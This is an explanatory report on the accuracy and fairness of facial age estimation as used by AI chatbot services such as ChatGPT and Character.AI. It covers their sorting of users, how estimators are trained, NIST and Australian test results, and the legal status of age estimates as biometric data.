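# The accuracy and fairness of facial age estimation for access to AI systems

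## Why AI services check ages, and the kinds of check they use

Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face, without identifying them. Companies that run AI chatbots have begun to use it to decide who gets the adult version of a product and who gets a version with tighter limits. It is one form of age assurance, which covers any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Chatbot companies seldom use the face check alone. ChatGPT and Character.AI, for example, first use other software to sort accounts and send only some users to the face check, so many users will never see it.

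### Why chatbots came to ask

Teenagers took up chatbots quickly, and not only for homework. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, an American group that advocates for sensible use of media by children. In that study more than 70 percent of US teenagers turned to AI chatbots for companionship, and half used AI companions regularly. (A companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character.)

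By the end of October 2025, a growing number of families had sued after their teenage children became attached to chatbots made by Character.AI and OpenAI and then went through mental health crises or died by suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counted seven suits against OpenAI over psychological harm in 2025. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cited two laws, the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243, as reasons why a box that users tick to say they are over 18 would no longer be enough. Colorado and Georgia had also passed chatbot laws by August 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *AI companion and chatbot app age assurance regulations*, a guide from Persona, which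 sells age checks.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to check ages. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, which requires knowing which users are adults. OpenAI's own advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, and the company postponed it indefinitely in early March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), still found no launch date, and ChatGPT was still restricting erotic requests from everyone. OpenAI's age check is therefore already running, but one of the products that was to depend on it has not launched.

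### Four kinds of check and two kinds of error

Self-declaration is the oldest method. The user enters a date of birth or ticks a box, and the service accepts the answer without checking it. This costs nothing, but it does not stop anyone who is willing to lie.

Age prediction means estimating a user's age from account data and behaviour, such as the hours when the person is active. The user does nothing and may not know that it is happening. The age assurance industry has tended to call this age inference, and Biometric Update, in *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*, complained that OpenAI's use of "prediction" confused terms that an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566-1, is supposed to settle. The method needs an account history, which may not reflect the person using the account. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* gives the example of a family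 computer, where a child can inherit the "adult" profile that a parent's use has built up.

Facial age estimation needs no history of the user, so a service can use it on a new user in the first minute if they have a camera and agree to use it.

Age verification confirms a person's age against a trusted record, usually a passport or a driving licence. Companies use the term loosely. OpenAI, for example, invites users to "verify" their age with a selfie, but the result is an estimate unless someone compares the selfie with a document.

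KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, judges in its *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) that no existing signal is good enough alone, because each has a problem with either accuracy or availability. The report also highlights services that people can use without an account. These providers must stop underage visitors they know nothing about, so they cannot predict age from behaviour. Minors may also have more reason to cheat, because the check blocks access to what they came for.

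Any of the methods can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person under the age limit whom the check accepts as an adult, such as a 15-year-old who gets the adult chatbot because the software judges from their face that they are 27. A false negative is an adult whom the check fails to recognise as one, such as a 31-year-old whose account is switched to the teenage version after they ask for help with school algebra late at night. "Positive" here means "judged old enough"; an engineer who thinks of the system as a detector of minors will use the two terms the other way round.

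Many services that estimate age from faces set a challenge age above the actual age limit, for instance 25 where the limit is 18. Users who look younger than the challenge age have to pass a second check (the fallback check), often with an identity document. A 22-year-old is therefore a false negative even when the software correctly estimates their age as 22.

### How ChatGPT sorts its users

ChatGPT first relies on self-declaration, asking for an age when someone opens an account. OpenAI's terms set the minimum at 13. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. Anyone who claims to be an adult is initially treated as one. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body at Common Sense Media, opened accounts with ages from 13 to 19 for its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*, and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age.

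OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users on consumer accounts in January 2026, with the EU to follow some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses: how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people talk about. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of these signals or the cut-off. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may lose it after an update.

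An account that the model places under 18 moves to the teenage version, which the Institute describes as a set of prompts, filters and settings on top of ChatGPT rather than a separate model. The user can still study, write and ask questions, but ChatGPT cuts back on graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's head of youth and families as saying that OpenAI also instructs ChatGPT not to call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. OpenAI's stated policy is to default to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information.

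If an updated age prediction moves a user out of the adult version, the user gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT, and can start a check with Persona in the account settings to regain access. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government document, or both, as it may in Italy. If the user submits a document, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Users without a camera for a selfie can use a document instead. If Persona concludes that the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions, possibly after a short delay.

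OpenAI receives either a date of birth, presumably from the ID, or an age prediction, presumably from the selfie, but not the ID or selfie itself. Persona deletes the images within seven days of the check.

OpenAI stops predicting the age of an account once its owner has passed Persona's check. This helps adults whom the predictor has misjudged. But if the predictor correctly identifies a 16-year-old as a minor and Persona then mistakes their selfie for an adult's, the account loses both its restrictions and any further age prediction. An under-18 can therefore reach the adult version either by escaping the predictor or by being caught and then passing the face check.

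In January OpenAI promised that adults wrongly placed in the teenage version would "always" be able to get out quickly by taking a selfie. According to its help page, however, adults moved there by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, while everyone else has to check whether their account has the option. A fault in the mobile apps was also showing the option to people who could not use it.

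### How often the predictor gets it wrong

Adults began to complain as soon as ChatGPT's age-detection system spread. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described paying subscribers who had been put in the teenage version, and suggested that new accounts, late-night habits or questions on teenage subjects might be to blame. These anecdotes came largely from Reddit and don't show what share of adults was affected. Many of these people objected less to losing content than to having to prove their age to get it back. One wrote that a request for a selfie would be the moment to "cancel my subscription and delete my account". OpenAI had anticipated such objections when it first announced the plan, calling possible ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a trade worth making, as 404 Media reported in *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

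There is one figure for the opposite error. The Decoder, again following the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times took about 12 percent of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a rate like that would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. "At times" implies that the rate varied, and the figure dates from before the March postponement, so the predictor may well have improved since. There is also no matching figure for adults taken for minors. A company can make the share of minors who slip through as low as it likes by treating more adults as teenagers, so 12 percent could describe a fairly good predictor or a poor one, depending on how many adults it was restricting at the time. OpenAI gave no error rate of either kind when it announced the system. The misclassified minors would not get erotic chat today, since nobody does,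 but they would miss the teenage protections.

In September 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested from outside whether ChatGPT would move accounts to its teenage version. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours, about locker combinations, the start of puberty, summer camps and middle-school homework. No account moved to the teenage version. The testers then wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to that age, telling one tester that "at 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the accounts remained adult.

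The test used too few accounts to measure an error rate, and a week is short for a model that uses account age as a signal. The testers were also imitating teenagers, and their pattern of use may have resembled that of people at work. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the safer version when information is incomplete. An account that is a few days old and whose user repeatedly claims to be 13 would seem to be a clear case for that default. Fowler (2026), a member of the Institute, concludes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or demand stronger proof of age before it lets people in. The second option would require something like a face check before people could use a service with more than a billion weekly users.

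The Institute has taken a position in this debate, rating ChatGPT, including its teenage version, an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. It discloses in the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it receives funding from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it reviews. OpenAI saw a draft before publication and could propose factual corrections.

### Character.AI and the larger platforms

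Character.AI, where users talk to invented or borrowed characters, has gone further than OpenAI. On 29 October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose "open-ended" chat, meaning free conversation with its characters, by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then it limited minors to two hours of these chats a day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way.

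Character.AI's check runs in nearly the same order as ChatGPT's. Software looks at account data first, and a user it classifies as an adult doesn't have to do anything, as PiunikaWeb (2025) explained during the rollout. A user it classifies as under 18 moves to the restricted version at once and can contest this with a selfie through Persona. Persona asks for an ID only if the selfie doesn't settle the matter, and Character.AI says it never sees the ID. The face check is a fallback here as well, but a mistake has greater consequences. A misclassified adult loses the conversations that are Character.AI's product, whereas on ChatGPT they lose only some subjects and features.

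It is less clear how widely the check applies. In November 2025 it covered only the United States, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported no interruption. Later guides for parents contradict one another. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, says that under-18s can watch videos and scenes but cannot converse with the AI, and that users who want the conversations must verify their age with a selfie and may have to provide more. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says that Character.AI has no age verification and only asks for a date of birth, which a child can easily fake. Both guides may have been accurate when written, or for the accounts their writers tried, but a British parent could not tell from them whether a face check exists.

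Google and Meta also make chatbots, but their better-known age checks are on older platforms. Google's YouTube infers age from how people use the site, and Biometric Update puts OpenAI's predictor in the same category. Ortutay likens ChatGPT's automatic placement of minors to Meta's teen accounts on Instagram, which have stricter content, chat and privacy settings. Adults have complained of being taken for children on YouTube, Instagram and ChatGPT. All these systems rely first on behaviour and then, if the company uses it, on the face.

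The same company, Persona, often runs that second step. Its customers for age checks include OpenAI, Character.AI, Roblox, Substack and Reddit, and Discord has run an experiment with it. If Persona's software misjudges an adult's age from their face, it may therefore make the same mistake on a chatbot, a game and a discussion forum.

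## How software estimates age from a face

A face check estimates a person's age from a photograph and compares it with an age limit. In a 2026 briefing, POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes three steps: the system captures an image, converts it into numbers that describe the face, and matches those numbers against patterns from faces of known age. A working product must also find the face in the picture, test whether a live person is in front of the camera, and decide what to do with the estimate.

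Outsiders know little about how any one commercial product estimates age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of age estimators, but it measures their output without examining how they work. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers. Persona, which runs the selfie checks for ChatGPT and Character.AI, is not among those developers.

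*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of how an estimator works internally. It describes SwinAge, which the team designed for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which holds about 1.5 billion identities. SwinAge flags records in which the face and the declared date of birth disagree, for an operator to review. Its purpose differs from that of a chatbot's age check, but the processing is much the same.

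### From selfie to verdict

The user takes a selfie on a phone or laptop, in whatever light is available. Liveness detection then tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo or a screen. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a set of slides on the NIST test, notes that services usually need this step but that NIST does not measure it. NIST's error rates therefore assume that the photo was taken of a real person in front of the camera.

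Next the software finds the face. SwinAge uses a small separate network that also marks the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then aligns the face by rotating, shifting and scaling the picture until those points land on fixed positions in a frame of 112 by 112 pixels. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in years between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. One guess four years too high and another two years too low give an MAE of three. SwinAge's MAE was 3.77 years without alignment and 2.94 with it. Alignment corrects a tilted head but not one turned to the side, which comes out distorted.

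The aligned face goes into a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable settings called weights. Most of the network (28.9 million of SwinAge's 36 million weights) converts pixels into features, numbers that capture both fine detail and the overall shape of the face. A smaller final part converts the features into an estimated age. The whole pipeline takes about 0.005 seconds per image on a graphics processor. The commercial algorithms that NIST timed on a single ordinary processor core took 0.03 to 1.2 seconds.

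A neural network of this kind outputs an age for any image, even one without a face, so earlier steps have to filter out unsuitable images.

The last step is to apply a decision rule, chosen by the operator of the service, to the network's estimate. Many services compare the estimate with their challenge age. SwinAge instead treats a person as over 18 only if the estimate exceeds 18 by some margin, treats them as under 18 only if it falls short by the same margin, and checks documents for the cases in between.

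### Training on faces of known age

Developers train the network on photographs of people with recorded ages. The network estimates an age, and the training program compares it with the recorded one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Athar and colleagues did this with 1.45 million images over about 60 hours. They trained only the final part of the network. The larger part came from a face recognition network, and they left it unchanged because retraining it improved the MAE by only 0.03 years.

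The rule for scoring a gap during training is called the loss, and it has to cope with records that are wrong. If *e* is the gap in years, SwinAge's loss is

(1 − λ) · e²/2 + λ · (1 − exp(−e²/2σ²)),

where σ is 3 years and λ rises from 0 to 1 as training goes on. At the start, a gap of 30 years costs 450 and a gap of 3 years costs 4.5, so large gaps dominate and the network learns quickly. By the end, the same two gaps cost about 1 and 0.39. A five-year-old whom a clerk recorded as 35 then has little more influence than an ordinary near miss.

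The simplest method, regression, outputs a single age. Other designs produce a distribution over ages. The network might give a face a 30 percent chance of being 17, 40 percent of being 18 and 30 percent of being 19, and the software then takes the average, 18. Some developers also spread out the training target, so that a photo of a 20-year-old counts partly as an example of 19 and 21, because people of neighbouring ages look alike. Another design, ordinal regression, estimates whether the person is older than each of a series of ages, such as 15 and 16, and combines the results. A distribution could show an age check how likely the person is to be under 18, but a service that keeps only the average loses that information.

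The remaining option is to train a classifier to give a yes/no answer, such as whether the person is over 25, without estimating an age. NIST let developers submit such classifiers alongside their ordinary age estimators. Hanaoka and colleagues found no evidence that the classifiers did better than comparing an estimated age with the threshold, though it seems reasonable to expect them to, because they need not learn to tell 50 from 60.

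However, the test was weak because most developers had built no separate classifier. Their yes/no function just compared their own age estimate with the threshold, so the two error rates were the same. Where the rates differed, rounding could be the reason. One developer, Unissey, outputs only whole years and answered yes only to ages above 25, so its function was really testing for 26. NIST has since made the function optional and changed its output from a yes or no to a score at ages 13, 16, 18, 21 and 25 (Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother, 2025, *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)*). It now wants the function only from developers who do something more sophisticated than comparing an estimate with a threshold. Few developers seem to have tried to gain an advantage this way, and none has demonstrated one in NIST's test so far.

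### Why the error persists

Genes, habits and sun exposure make people age at different speeds, and a photograph shows only the result. APPA-REAL, a public set of photographs, includes both people's true ages and the ages that others thought they looked. SwinAge's error on this set was 4.75 years against the true ages and 4.22 years against the apparent ages, which suggests that the software partly measures how old someone looks.

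NIST has further evidence for this. Some algorithms can accept a second photograph of the same person, along with the person's age when it was taken. This cut the MAE of Idemia's algorithm from 3.02 to 1.99 years and Neurotechnology's from 5.49 to 3.63. A person who looks young for their age in one photograph probably does in another. It's hard to see how an age check could use this, though, because a service that had such a photograph and knew its date could calculate the person's current age. NIST now asks developers to name a real-world use for the function before they submit it.

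The age labels used for training can also be inaccurate. People round their ages down, so someone aged 18 years and 11 months says 18, and a network trained on stated ages may underestimate slightly. This bias is fairly harmless for a check at 18 because it makes the check stricter. Clerks also mistype dates, and some people know their date of birth only approximately.

Deliberate lies are a harder problem because they don't cancel out. SwinAge is meant to catch false birth dates, but Athar and colleagues had to train it on declared birth dates, and they warn that a model trained this way learns to reproduce those records. Its MAE of 2.94 years measures error against registered ages, not real ones. If many 16-year-olds had registered as 18, the model would learn to estimate 16-year-old faces as 18, and testing wouldn't reveal the error because the test labels would contain the same false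 ages. Athar and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each source of birth dates and checking a resident's successive records against one another. A chatbot company that trained an estimator on the birth dates users typed in at sign-up would have a worse problem, because its data would come from the people with the most reason to lie.

Training sets are also uneven. They hold few images of children under five and people over 70, and when examples are scarce or a face is ambiguous, a guess towards the middle of the age range is safer. On every set of photographs, SwinAge overestimates the ages of younger people and underestimates those of older people, with the crossover between 30 and 40. For people under 20, the overestimate was 0.3 years on the identity photographs and 0.8 on a set of mugshots, but 4.8 and 5.8 years on two sets of celebrity pictures, where styling probably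 plays a part. This bias is a problem for chatbots because overestimating teenagers' ages makes it easier for them to pass as adults.

Some groups of people are also scarce in the data. Athar and colleagues had only 42 test images of transgender people, from 26 individuals, and could not report an error rate for them. A 2026 study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cited by POST, found that a shortage of good, representative data was the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness, and that the market was unlikely to fix it alone.

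### The same face on different days

The software also makes errors because its estimates for the same person vary between photographs. The artist Noah Kalina has taken a self-portrait in the same pose every day since 2000, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures, covering his early twenties to his early forties. His true age rises by 1/365 of a year each day, but the estimates of the 33 algorithms changed by 0.95 to 3.1 years on average between consecutive photographs. The standard deviation of the error, a measure of its spread, was about two years for the most consistent algorithms and about five for the least consistent. The main things that changed from day to day were clothes, hair, room lighting and noise in the camera's sensor, none of which should affect an age estimate.

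All six algorithms in NIST's first round overestimated Kalina's age, usually by around five years, and underestimated it in few photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues could not explain why. Something in his appearance may make him look older, or the algorithms may pick up information from outside the face. The five-year figure comes from one man and cannot be applied to anyone else, but it shows that a large error can persist for decades, even when the camera and the person's beard change.

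One experiment used a 60-second phone video of NIST researcher Patrick Grother. The software estimated his age in each of 1,688 frames. The estimates varied considerably even while he sat almost still, and more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher in the first half, when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. NIST has since added 30-second videos of 482 people looking at a camera, which should show how typical his results are.

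For someone near the challenge age, the outcome of a selfie check depends partly on chance, so taking a second selfie can change it. NIST's main results do not cover this because they exclude sessions in which a person can present their face again. Averaging over many video frames should reduce the random variation, but it would not correct an error like Kalina's, which appears in nearly every picture.

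NIST compared border photographs of 9,181 people aged 14 to 36 with and without glasses. In the first round, four of the six algorithms made larger errors when people wore glasses. Algorithms from Dermalog and Incode overestimated ages more with glasses, and one from Yoti did so only for women. One from ROC overestimated more without glasses, while those from Neurotechnology and Unissey underestimated the ages of people wearing them. Because the effect varies by algorithm, a service cannot correct for it with a general rule. It would have to test the product it had bought or ask users to take their glasses off.

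### Poor photographs

The quality of the image can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's algorithm yoti-003 had an MAE of 2.4 years on police mugshots and 4.3 years on photographs from US border crossings. Mugshots are sharp, well lit and nearly frontal. Border officers photograph travellers quickly with a webcam, so the head is often turned, and a bright background can leave the face dark. The stored pictures are only 240 by 300 pixels, with an average of 38 pixels between the eyes.

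Part of that gap comes from a difference in populations, since the mugshots show people arrested in the United States and the border photographs show travellers entering it. Photographs from immigration offices make a fairer comparison with the border ones because they show a similar mix of people in good conditions. On these, yoti-003 had an MAE of 3.3 years. Other algorithms were less sensitive to the type of photograph. Idemia's idemia-001 had an MAE of 2.1 years on mugshots and 2.5 on border photographs, and Unissey's algorithm did slightly better on border photographs than on the office ones.

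A one-year difference in average error can understate the effect on a threshold decision. With yoti-003, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 estimated to be 25 or over rose from 5.6 percent on the office photographs to 19.7 percent on the border photographs. With idemia-002, it rose from 0.9 to 1.3 percent. A company that tests its age check only on good photographs could therefore underestimate how many minors it admits by a lot or a little, depending on the supplier.

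NIST has not worked out how much blur, darkness and a turned head each contribute to the error. It has begun to look at resolution, and its results page now breaks down the error by the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. None of NIST's four large photo sets consists of selfies taken at home. A modern phone camera has far more pixels than the border webcams, but nobody is there to turn on a light or ask the user to face the camera.

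### Is an age estimate biometric data?

The rules that apply depend on whether this processing counts as handling biometric data. If it does, a company could need explicit consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and could owe damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

The GDPR has two tests that give different answers for age checks. Its definition of biometric data depends on whether the data "allow or confirm" the unique identification of a person. Its stricter rules for special categories of data apply to biometric data only when a company processes the data to identify someone, which is plainly not the purpose of an age check. The dispute is over whether the data could be used to identify someone, and whether that should matter if the company doesn't use them that way.

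In *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, Marshalkin (2026) tests whether age estimators can identify people. Marshalkin took 14 neural networks, including several age estimators, and used the features they compute between the image and the answer to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Marshalkin set each network's cut-off so that it wrongly matched 1 percent of pairs showing different people, then counted how many pairs showing the same person it missed. On the easiest set of photographs, a face recognition network missed 0.23 percent, while the age estimators missed between 27 and 95 percent. On pairs taken up to 30 years apart, the age estimators missed 96 to 98 percent. Under official standards for face recognition, the miss rate should be below 5 percent at a cut-off a hundred times stricter. Marshalkin concludes that age estimators cannot identify people,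 and that features which exist for milliseconds should not fall under rules written for stored face templates.

Marshalkin discloses working for Sumsub, which sells an age estimator. The estimator that missed only 27 percent was Sumsub's. A network with no information about identity would have missed about 99 percent, so "at or near chance" describes the results for the harder photographs but not the easy ones. Marshalkin also trained an additional layer to look for identity in each network's features. With that layer, the Sumsub estimator missed 2 percent on the easy set, but it still missed 67 percent across the age gaps and 28 percent when one photograph was in profile.

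Critics can use that last experiment to argue that the features should be treated as biometric from the start, as a precaution. If the features hold enough information to recognise some people after a little extra training, someone who obtained the system could misuse it. Marshalkin replies that the same argument would apply to ordinary photographs, which also contain everything needed for recognition. The GDPR doesn't treat photographs as biometric data until someone processes them in a way that allows identification. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) is closer to the critics' view. It describes age estimation as using biometric data and calls the privacy risks "somewhat controversial".

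In 2022, after working with Yoti, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded that facial age estimation does not involve special category data because it is not used to identify individuals. The regulator left open whether the process creates biometric data. In its 2024 guidance, it said that data may be biometric if identification is possible, even if the company does not intend to identify anyone, and however briefly the data exist. POST summarises the current UK position as being that facial age estimation "generally" falls outside the special category.

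Elsewhere the answers vary. European guidelines on video cameras exempt systems that only sort people by characteristics such as age, but later guidelines on face recognition take a broader view. In 2025 the French regulator ruled that age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops were neither necessary nor proportionate, but it avoided the classification. Those cameras monitored every customer, whereas a chatbot user chooses to take a selfie. The regulator's 2022 guidance accepts online estimation if the user consents and the processing stays on the user's device. Illinois courts have held that measuring the geometry of a face is enough to trigger the law, whatever the purpose.

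Marshalkin acknowledges that an estimator built on a frozen face recognition network would retain identity information, but says that no deployed age estimator is built that way. SwinAge is, though its features reveal little new information to India's Aadhaar system, which already holds residents' faces, fingerprints and iris scans.

The dispute covers only part of what happens to a chatbot user's picture. A selfie is personal data under every interpretation of the law, and Persona may keep it for days after the features are deleted. For some ChatGPT users, Persona also matches the selfie with the photograph on an identity document. This is face recognition, and the defence of age estimation does not extend to it.

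## What independent accuracy tests have found

Suppliers of age estimators publish error rates for their software, but they choose the photographs and measure the errors themselves. Two large tests have each compared rival products in the same way. NIST has run software from more than 20 developers on millions of government photographs, and in 2025 an Australian trial tested 13 vendors' estimators using selfies, trials in schools and mystery shoppers.

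### How NIST runs its test

NIST published its first report on age estimation in 2014 and opened the current test in September 2023. Any developer worldwide can enter for free, but each can submit only once every four months. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers using photographs it keeps private, so developers cannot tune their software to the test photographs.

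Entry to NIST's tests is voluntary, so a supplier that expects a poor result can stay out. The entries are prototypes, which the supplier may never sell in that form. Innovatrics's software, one of the most accurate, takes up about 2.5 gigabytes. The Swiss company Privately, whose age check can run inside the user's browser, kept its entry under 20 megabytes and finished in the top 20 when NIST ranked algorithms by region of birth, according to Biometric Update. A company that wants to keep face images on users' phones may not be able to use the highest-ranked software.

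The 11.5 million photographs consist of about 6.2 million visa pictures from US consulates in Mexico, 2.7 million pictures from border crossings, 1.5 million mugshots and 1.1 million pictures from immigration offices. The mugshot records give only a year of birth, so even a perfect estimator would show some error on them.

NIST's main measure is the MAE, but Hanaoka and colleagues also report the median error and the average signed error, which shows whether estimates tend to be too old or too young. On the visa photographs, the best algorithm in the August 2025 results, from Regula, had an MAE of 2.58 years. Half of its estimates fell within 1.88 years of the true age, so a minority of large errors raised the average. Its estimates were 1.18 years too high on average.

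The MAE also depends on who is in the pictures. In NIST's first round, the best algorithm was off by an average of about four months for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Two suppliers can therefore quote very different figures for equally good software if one tested mainly on children.

### Gains since 2014, and a wide spread

NIST kept the visa photographs from its 2014 study, so it can measure progress on identical pictures. The best MAE in 2014 was 4.27 years. It fell to 3.08 in May 2024, with an algorithm from Incode, and to Regula's 2.58 in August 2025. (NIST's written summary still gives 3.1, because it describes the six algorithms of the first round.)

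Nine of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 results did worse on these photographs than the 2014 leader, which dates from 2013. None of the 33 came closer to the true age than that older software on more than 67 percent of the pictures, which shows how much luck there is in any single estimate.

The table gives the MAE in years for people aged 18 to 24, for eight of the 33 algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues tested.

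| Algorithm | Mugshots | Immigration offices | Border crossings | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| innovatrics-001 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| regula-000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| idemia-001 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| cognitec-000 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| roc-001 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| yoti-003 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| inbut-000 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| hzailu-001 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 7.8 |

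The difference in accuracy between suppliers can be larger than the improvement made over a decade. On the immigration office photographs, the worst algorithm's average error was more than two and a half times the best one's. The ranking also depends on the type of photograph. Innovatrics is the most accurate on mugshots and border photographs, Regula is the most accurate on the office photographs, and Regula and Cognitec tie for first on visa photographs. The entry from Brno University of Technology (inbut-000) does reasonably well on mugshots but is off by about ten years on visa photographs.

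A new version of an algorithm can be less accurate than the old one on some images. ROC's second entry improved on its first for young adults in mugshots, office photographs and border photographs. But on the full visa set, which covers all ages, its MAE rose from 3.81 to 4.55 years, worse than the 2014 leader's. A service that has checked its supplier's software would therefore have to check it again after an update.

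### Several companies in first place

Many companies can truthfully claim to lead because there are four photo sets, several measures and a dozen demographic groups. In August 2025 Cognitec's *News, Announcements and Events* (2025) announced that the company had the best average ranking across two sexes and six regions of birth. By January 2026 Regula was first by region, Innovatrics held the top two places on mugshots, and Yoti led a new ranking by image resolution.

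Vendors' rankings also change quickly. Hanaoka told a conference that Idemia had the lowest error in August 2024 but was third by April 2025, and warned, "Accuracy today != accuracy tomorrow". Dermalog had two of the weaker entries in August 2025, but in the update of 15 May 2026 it had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

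The four leading companies were within 0.3 years of one another on the mugshots of 18- to 24-year-olds. Kalina's daily self-portraits showed that one person's estimate can change by more than that overnight, so a difference of one or two places in the ranking is of little use to a chatbot company choosing a supplier. It is more useful to know whether a supplier does well on all four photo sets.

### The test for ages 13 to 16

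NIST publishes separate results for ages 13 to 16 under the heading Child Online Safety. The measures suit a service meant only for that age group, such as a teenage chat room. One measure is a weighted average of the MAE across the four years of age. The others are true and false positive rates, where "positive" means "judged to be 13 to 16", not "judged to be an adult". The true positive rate is the share of 13- to 16-year-olds whom the software places in the band. There are two false positive rates for people wrongly placed there, one for ages 8 to 12 and one for ages 17 to 22.

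In October 2024 Yoti had the lowest weighted MAE, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Its true positive rate was 0.57, so the software put more than four in ten teenagers outside the band. The band is only four years wide, so a two-year error in one direction is enough to push half of its members out. Yoti's false positive rate for children aged 8 to 12 was 0.083, or about one in twelve.

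Yoti still led in mid-2025 with an error of about 2.02 years, while the tenth-best vendor's was 3.86, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Yoti's earlier leading score was probably calculated differently, because that older entry was still in NIST's tables and would otherwise have kept the lead.

In March 2026, ROC claimed first place for this age group, counting only each vendor's latest submission (ROC, 2026). Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* noted that the same algorithm ranked 15th on false positives for ages 8 to 12 and 25th for ages 17 to 22. A low average error evidently does not guarantee good decisions at the edges of the age band.

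The results are only a rough guide to how a chatbot's age check would treat teenagers. They appear to come from the visa photographs, which show people who applied in Mexico, since Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) describes its first place for ages 13 to 16 as a result on "Visa" images. The true positive rate also counts all misses equally, so a 15-year-old estimated at 17 counts the same as one estimated at 27, though only the latter would pass a challenge age of 25.

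### Australia's trial

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body that certifies age-check products, ran the Age Assurance Technology Trial for the Australian government and published its final report in August 2025. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including document checks and inference from existing data, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Thirteen vendors entered age estimators. Most of the estimators the trial describes use a selfie, and a few use voice or hand movements. Persona, which was missing from NIST's August 2025 results, took part.

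The testers used three methods. In the laboratory, they sent images to each vendor's server and recorded the age it returned. In schools, pupils completed a check by themselves after a briefing. Mystery shoppers went through the process as ordinary users. The laboratory method is less strict than NIST's because the vendor receives the test images and runs the software itself, but the images are much closer to those a chatbot would receive.

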